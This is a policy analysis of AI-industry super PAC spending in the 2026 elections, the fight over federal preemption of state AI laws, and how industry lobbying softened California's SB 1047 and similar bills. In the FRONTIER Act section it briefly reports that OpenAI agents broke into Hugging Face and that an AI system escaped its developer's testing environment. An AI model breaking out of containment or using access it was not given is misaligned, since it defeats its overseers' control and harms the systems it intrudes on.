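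By mid-February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In total, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge's total for the two networks is $21.3 million, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. By either count, more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

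The best-known advertisements against Bores, a former Palantir employee, accused him of profiting from technology that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used for deportations. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder, was one of the network's donors, which suggests that the network chose the message for its effect on Manhattan Democrats. Bores cited the attacks in his campaign as proof that AI investors feared him. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

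In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups ran advertisements promising to fight President Trump and only occasionally mentioned the industries that paid for them, according to Fortune (2026).

Bores finished second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. The result is weak evidence that AI money decides elections. Lasher was already expected to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him, as Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg's contribution was larger than Leading the Future's total spending on the race.

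Lasher's views also make it hard to call the result a victory for lighter regulation. He campaigned on AI safety too, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not support. According to an article reposted by Encode AI, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. In its election-night statement, the network did not mention Bores and said it supported "strong and smart guardrails".

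Leading the Future defeated a candidate who had written an AI safety law, but the winner also advocates AI regulation. Any gain for the group came from the effect on politicians elsewhere, who saw the defeated candidate lose his race but also saw another network spend at least $13 million to defend him.

### How win rates mislead

After the November elections a Fairshake spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

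All races: (74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 = 91%

Competitive races: 10 ÷ 18 = 56%

The record is even worse when measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to losing candidates. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, but Brown won anyway.

A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. According to White's figures, which combine AI and crypto groups, such safe bets made up 61% of the groups' contests and 18% of their spending. These gifts can still be useful to the donor, since a safe incumbent may remember who helped, but the wins are not evidence that the money changed a result.

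Nearly all the candidates that the AI networks supported won their primaries, but Public First put more than half of its money behind its one losing candidate. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 26 candidates had won (96%), as had 10 of Public First's 11 (91%). Public First spent at least $13 million on the candidate who lost, Bores. Just before the vote, it had spent about $10 million on him, out of a reported total of roughly $16.6 million for all congressional races.

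In the general election, AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White's figure for the share spent on competitive contests is higher, at 72%, because it includes crypto groups and close primaries.

The table shows AI groups' spending in the competitive seats that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. The amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

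| Seat | AI group and position | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
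| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back, for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | $977,000 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
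| Colorado 8th | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |

About $7.6 million of this $10.1 million, or 76%, went to the losing side. Leading the Future lost both of its races, while Public First won two of three. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside both networks. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, which would make the industry's record slightly worse.

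The results in the table reflect party more than AI. Every unsuccessful effort supported a Republican, in a year when Democrats won both chambers, and three of the four successful efforts helped a Democrat. Marques and Buckhout did win the primaries in which the networks supported them. The sample is lopsided by party, and it is also small because a few seats were still undecided.

AI came up in some campaigns. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. An AI network's support for Graham may have helped Andrews make this attack, but the result doesn't show how many votes it changed.

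### Donors who changed their minds

Leading the Future had trouble keeping its donors even before the election. The super PAC had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused. The New York Times reported the message on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

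OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before Brockman's message, the company said in a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which later claimed some of the credit for Brockman's decision. The employees' pledge was much smaller than the $25 million that Leading the Future lost, but frontier developers compete hard for researchers and have reason to care when their staff are angry.

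A spokesman for Conway said in October that the investor regretted giving to the network. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Also in October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark was unusually frank, since OpenAI's president had made one of the largest AI donations of the cycle, but it also helped OpenAI distance itself from an unpopular group.

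The two networks describe the elections differently. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its role, since most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races lost, and Democrats had many other advantages. Leading the Future bases its claim of success mainly on the primaries. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News in the spring that early successes had let it expand and support more candidates who want a national framework. The network has allies in the new Congress, but many held safe seats and would have won without its help.

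### Can money work without winning races?

Research on campaign contributions gives reason to doubt that money easily buys policy. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against what donors wanted. In their own analysis, a legislator's party, beliefs and voters explained votes far better than donations did.

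They also argued that federal decisions are worth so much to companies that, if contributions reliably bought them, companies would give far more than they do. The argument fits AI well. The $79 million that all the AI groups together spent on federal races is less than half of one percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The 2003 article is less relevant to the Fairshake strategy because it appeared seven years before super PACs existed and mostly concerns recorded votes and legally limited contributions to candidates. A threat to spend against a legislator, like the help lobbyists give their allies, would have its effect before any vote, when the legislator decides not to introduce a bill or asks for a weaker one.

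*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), by Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, offers a different explanation for the small sums. In their model, an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to support an opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never has to spend the money. Donations would then reflect only a small part of the group's influence, and low spending could be a sign that its threats worked. The theory is difficult to test because the FEC's records look the same whether a threat worked or was never made.

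The crypto industry's experience supports both views. The industry's 2025 law passed a few months after Fairshake's victories, and some Democrats who voted for it may have had Brown's defeat in mind. But Republicans controlled Congress and Trump wanted the law, so it might well have passed anyway. In September 2026, before Fairshake's defeats in November, a Senate vote to advance the industry's next major bill failed because of Democratic opposition (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*).

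In AI policy, some politicians clearly were not deterred. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before he won Michigan's Senate seat. Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. But these cases are public, and a legislator who decided against sponsoring a safety bill after Bores lost would have had no reason to announce it.

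## Should federal law override state AI laws?

Leading the Future's main aim is a single federal AI law. This depends on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress often specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. A federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, and a president cannot do so alone. Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a White House proposal and a bipartisan draft, but Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI rules.

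### What each kind of preemption would leave in force

A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, while a federal ceiling bars them from going further. A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules to replace them. Congress could also ban state AI laws permanently without replacing them with federal rules.

Suppose State A requires frontier developers to have an outside safety audit every year, State B requires one every three years, and State C has no such law. If Congress adopts a federal rule, it will require an audit every two years. Developers would then owe the following audits:

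| What Congress passes | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Every year | Every two years | Every two years |
| Ceiling | Every two years | Every two years | Every two years |
| Three-year moratorium, no federal rule | None for three years, then every year | None for three years, then every three years | None |
| Permanent ceiling, no federal rule | None | None | None |

If the federal government sets no AI requirements of its own, a federal ceiling on state requirements amounts to deregulation, because no government would require an audit. In that case, a moratorium on state AI laws has the same effect while it lasts.

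A federal floor is harder to apply than it appears in the table, because someone has to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state requires more frequent audits than federal law does but lets developers choose any auditor, while federal law requires a government-licensed one. The state's audits are perhaps less independent, and a court could reasonably find either law stricter.

### The industry's argument

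The case for overriding state laws has five premises:

1. State AI laws conflict with one another.
2. Complying with all of them is expensive.
3. Small developers suffer most.
4. The resulting delay helps China.
5. Congress can put a good national standard in their place.

In a January 2026 Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, the attorney general repeated President Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The best evidence for this is that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). But most bills never become law, and laws can differ without conflicting. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, finds the transparency rules in the frontier safety laws of California,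 New York and Illinois substantially identical, which means a developer can obey all three at once.

Supporters of preemption can answer that the laws will diverge. Illinois has already added outside audits, and Bullock expects states to pass more ambitious laws between 2027 and 2029. Supporters can also object to California setting policy for people who cannot vote there. But that objection would apply to state rules on many other products, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

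The cost of complying depends on how different the laws are. Suppose a developer spends $2 million to comply with one state's law and $200,000 to adapt its documents for each additional state:

Three states: $2 million + (2 × $200,000) = $2.4 million

Fifty states: $2 million + (49 × $200,000) = $11.8 million

With these invented figures, a single national law would save $400,000 in the first case and $9.8 million in the second. The current frontier safety laws look more like the first case. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general description of how it manages risk. Complying with a law this way costs little, though the law may not achieve much. The cost argument is more persuasive against broader laws, such as Colorado's original 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, which also applied to employers and others who merely used AI.

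The example also shows why small companies might suffer most. A saving of $9.8 million is about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly a quarter of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $40 million a year. However, start-ups have a better case against general AI laws than against frontier safety laws, which apply to few of them.

Trump wrote in November 2025 that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". If the American lead is only a few months, delaying each new model by even a few weeks would matter. But California's law requires developers to publish documents, not to get permission before a release. The federal government did take a leading American model off the market in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw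 it from everyone. Supporters of preemption could reply that a state might one day require licences, and that the Fable episode shows the need for a clear federal law.

The premise that Congress can supply a national standard was the weakest of the five in 2025, when the main proposal contained no standard. It is stronger now. Bullock argues that federal agencies can write and enforce detailed technical rules that no state agency could manage. Under Illinois's law, for example, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors an incentive to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and ban conflicts of interest.

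This is a good argument for a federal law, but it does not show that the law must forbid stricter state ones. A federal minimum that states could exceed would build the same expertise. The case for barring stricter state laws is largely political, since Republicans and companies may refuse to accept federal duties unless they get relief from state laws. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), from the think tank TechFreedom, similarly argues that preemption cannot happen without a deal between the parties. Such a deal is risky because Congress rarely revisits a subject quickly. States have found AI laws much easier to pass than Congress has, so barring stricter state laws could leave the country with 2026's rules for much more powerful models.

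### Companies that want one law, and companies that changed their minds

Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and the backers of Leading the Future want one federal law. So does Anthropic, but Amodei opposed the 2025 moratorium as too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has moved towards accepting some state laws. In March 2025 it asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Matching state laws give a company much of the uniformity that a federal law would, and when New York adopted a law close to California's in December 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the two states' similar approach. The company still preferred a federal standard.

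The trade association NetChoice supported the 2025 moratorium but criticised the June 2026 draft, which would also have suspended many state laws. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The complaint may be fair, but it suggests NetChoice cares about how strict the rules are as well as how many governments write them.

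### The 2025 moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans would not have needed Democratic votes. The ban came with no federal AI standard. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ban.

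Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort and argued that state regulation would hold back the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

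The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Still, despite support from the House and powerful senators, the companies could not keep Republicans united behind even the shorter ban.

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Trump publicly backed the idea. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that no one could argue the provision had anything to do with defence. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) calls this an apparent defeat for a powerful coalition of technology companies and for David Sacks.

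Nvidia, by contrast, kept the GAIN AI Act's chip limits out of the same bill. The two results fit Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that blocking a change is easier than making one.

### The December 2025 order and the Colorado lawsuit

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's remark. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

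JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not itself displace any state law. The Commerce Department has to identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to block the law. Commerce was due to publish its list of onerous laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

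According to Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, the task force could argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law. Both arguments look hard to win against a frontier safety law. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* weakened the commerce argument, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI that a state law could conflict with.

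The first case used other arguments. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* says the law imposed duties on developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to void a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argued that the law forced developers to discriminate by race and sex, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) also notes a dispute over developers' free speech.

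Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, before any court had decided the matter. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. Bullock calls it more business-friendly, and EPIC said it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The companies that disliked the original law therefore gained more in Colorado than they had from Congress in a year.

The lawsuit may not have caused the change, since Colorado had already postponed the law once and legislators were trying to amend it before xAI sued. The suit and the federal government's support for it probably made a rewrite more urgent. The case is also a poor guide to what would happen to California's or New York's safety law, because an equal-protection argument would not apply to either. A free-speech argument might, since those laws require companies to publish information about their models. xAI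 had already sued California in December 2025 over a different disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The threat to broadband money did not stop new safety laws either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and the Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, so a judge could disagree with it.

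### The White House's proposal to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the technology industry praised the plan because it would override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator. The plan would restrict state laws on catastrophic risk while putting almost no federal requirements in their place.

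The plan had exceptions. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep their generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material. Child safety had been an issue in the failed negotiations of 2025, so the exception removed one source of Republican opposition.

Even Republicans who wanted a national law disagreed about how much it should require of companies. Marsha Blackburn's plan differed from the White House's recommendations, which had not become law. Her bill, whose full title includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

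### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 for public comment before formal introduction. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a bill. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that Illinois's new safety bill also influenced the timing.

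The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Independent organisations licensed by CAISI would have audited these developers. Developers that broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. CAISI would have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed regulations.

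Bullock considers this the best federal plan for frontier safety anyone had introduced, but finds a gap in its audit rules. CAISI could punish a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the draft did not clearly require the developer to fix what the auditor found.

In exchange, the draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Supporters and critics disagreed about how many laws this covered. Roll Call reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarks. Preempting AB 2013 would have given xAI relief from a law it was challenging in court. The Washington Examiner reported that Illinois's SB 315 would survive. This is probably a mistake, since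 Trahan's office included Illinois's law, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could override all three frontier laws.

Bullock thinks courts would apply the wording more widely. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it. A state might regulate companies that deploy chatbots for children, as Idaho does, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the state was in effect regulating development. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a case about California's ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law already governed how slaughterhouses treated such animals, and the Supreme Court held that California could not get around it by regulating the sale of the meat.

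The draft united opponents who rarely agree:

- **Safety groups** objected to preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a co-founder of Public First, said the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but did not think they justified overriding the states.
- **Unions** representing teachers and flight attendants called it a giveaway to the AI industry.
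- **House Democrats' AI commission** said that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".
- **Chip Roy**, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".
- **The White House** had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return", although it proposed a licensed auditing system that no state had. But that system was for catastrophic risk, while the preemption clause could also have overridden state laws on child safety and civil rights. Bullock therefore considered the draft harmful as written, and argued that Congress should override state laws only on subjects it regulates itself.

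### The July incidents and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction when they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. That month OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Trahan's office quoted a supporter in its announcement who said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", and that such incidents should not stay secret.

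The sponsors had been revising their draft for seven weeks, so the incident is more likely to have affected how much attention the bill received than what was in it. The incident also gave both sides of the preemption dispute a new argument. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers over the internet is hard for any one state to police, which favours a federal law. But only states had binding rules on reporting such incidents, which was a reason not to suspend those rules before federal ones were working.

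The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three levels of requirements. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each model's abilities and risks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish and follow a safety plan and have an annual audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would need continuous outside assessment.

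The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so companies would have some protection against improvised action like the export controls on Fable 5.

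The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep laws that protect minors and rules for people who deploy or use AI. The bill's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal rules. The summary mentions no expiry date for the ban, whereas the ban in the June draft would have ended after three years.

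This was close to the exchange Bullock had recommended. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* called the act better than the draft but still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Congress became more willing to regulate AI after the summer's incidents, but it did not act much faster. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers were expressing broader support for regulating AI development by September. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in two committees that month, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

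### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won the House and Senate, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill calls for "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Trahan's office said the full text would follow.

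The change would remove much of what the industry wanted from a federal law. Companies would have to meet the federal requirements everywhere and could still face stricter ones in California. They would get uniform rules only if most states decided that the federal standard was good enough. That could happen if the standard is strong, because state legislators would have less reason to write their own, but a weak standard would leave the patchwork of state laws largely in place.

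A floor would also change the bargaining between the parties. Obernolte and Trahan's original compromise offered Republicans relief from state laws in return for federal duties. From January, Democrats will be able to pass a floor through the House on their own, but they will still need support from some Republican senators and Trump. Trump has asked for a single, minimally burdensome standard, whereas a floor would let states add stricter rules and might itself be burdensome. Republicans might accept a ceiling that covers only frontier safety rules in exchange for a weaker floor elsewhere, or they might demand a time limit on states' freedom to exceed the floor.

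Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. By the end of November, neither the litigation task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's theory had produced a court ruling against a state AI law. The frontier developers therefore still have to follow the states' rules, and a deadlock in Congress would leave those rules in place.

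## How state safety bills changed under industry pressure

The state safety laws that some companies want Congress to override are already milder than the bills legislators first wrote. State legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, and companies often publish their letters about it, so outsiders can look for the companies' influence in changes to the text.

The first step in tracing industry influence on a bill is to compare two versions and list what changed. The next is to look for an earlier document in which someone requested each change. A request for a specific number or deletion is better evidence than a general complaint. The last step is to ask whether the change weakened protection or fixed a flaw.

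In this section, a change to a bill counts as probable industry influence if a company asked for it beforehand and other evidence connects the request to the change. It counts as ordinary revision if legislators would probably have made it anyway, for instance because people outside the industry had found the same fault. If several explanations fit about equally well, the cause is undetermined. This test is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which also requires harm to the public interest. The test can miss requests that companies make in private.

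### The main provisions

Every version in the table is aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold column gives the further financial test.

| Bill and version | Main duty | Threshold | Time to report an incident | Maximum fine | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe; no release at unreasonable risk | Over $100 million in computing costs | 72 hours | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Attorney general, advised by a new Frontier Model Division |
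| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly outside audit | Same | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent danger | Attorney general |
| SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
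| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Safety plan; no release at unreasonable risk | Over $100 million in computing costs | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, mostly in California's wording | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office |

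The fines differ more than anything else. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the final SB 1047 would have allowed:

First violation: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million

Later violations: 30% × $1 billion = $300 million

SB 53 caps the penalty for the same developer at $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026.

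### SB 1047 before the August amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to plan for safety before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

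Some of the early pressure came from inside the industry and made the bill stricter. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter asking for more whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a passage from the letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that legislators then expanded the whistleblower section on the committee's recommendation. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled. By the same test that applies to companies, the employees probably influenced the bill.

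Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed company request on 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators adopted a long list of changes, and they adopted about half. The outcomes below come from the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over some of its work |
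| Before any harm occurs, penalise only a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements or imminent danger | Partly adopted |
| Consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
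| Remove an open-ended category of "other grave harms" | Rejected |

### What the August amendments did

The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors and publish anonymised safety reports. In July, Wiener told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that he was open to removing it. After he did, he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Industry pressure probably influenced the removal, which on balance weakened the bill because no agency would have had the job of checking every developer each year.

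The amended bill made up for some of this. Developers would have had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors would have faced binding rules. Outside audits would also have started in 2026 instead of 2028. But the final version required only a yearly audit, and developers could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. The June version had required an auditor's certificate before a developer could release a model.

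The June version of SB 1047 required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final version required "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that reasonable care is what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, and that courts already use this standard in most injury cases.

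Anthropic had complained about the old wording in its July letter, so it probably influenced this change too. The change was also partly a correction, because nobody knew which tests could provide assurance about a frontier model, and a careful developer might have broken the law without doing anything wrong. But the new wording let a developer defend itself by showing that its precautions were sensible, even if they gave little assurance.

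The amended bill let the attorney general obtain the large fines only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped its safety tests and released a model without causing harm or an imminent threat, the state could ask a court to order the tests but could not fine the developer for skipping them. Industry pressure probably influenced this change too. The change removed much of the reason to obey the rules before an accident. Anthropic argued that the state might be wrong about which precautions work, and that the threat of liability after a disaster would be enough. That argument is less persuasive for a catastrophe that costs more than the company could ever pay.

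Two other changes look like ordinary revision, which legislators would probably have made without Anthropic's letter. Under the June version, anyone who adjusted an existing model using enough computing power counted as a new developer. As computing became cheaper, the rule would have reached small companies and researchers, so the final version exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million. Open-source developers had raised similar worries. Legislators also changed the pricing rules, which had little to do with safety and drew objections from start-ups as well as large companies.

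### The letters and the threat to leave

The amendments did not win over most of the industry. A business coalition still opposed the bill in a letter that CCIA, a technology trade association, published on 23 August (CCIA, 2024). Its main complaint was that developers who released models openly would be liable for what other people did with them. The final text limited this liability to harm that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled", but a court would have had to decide what "materially enabled" meant.

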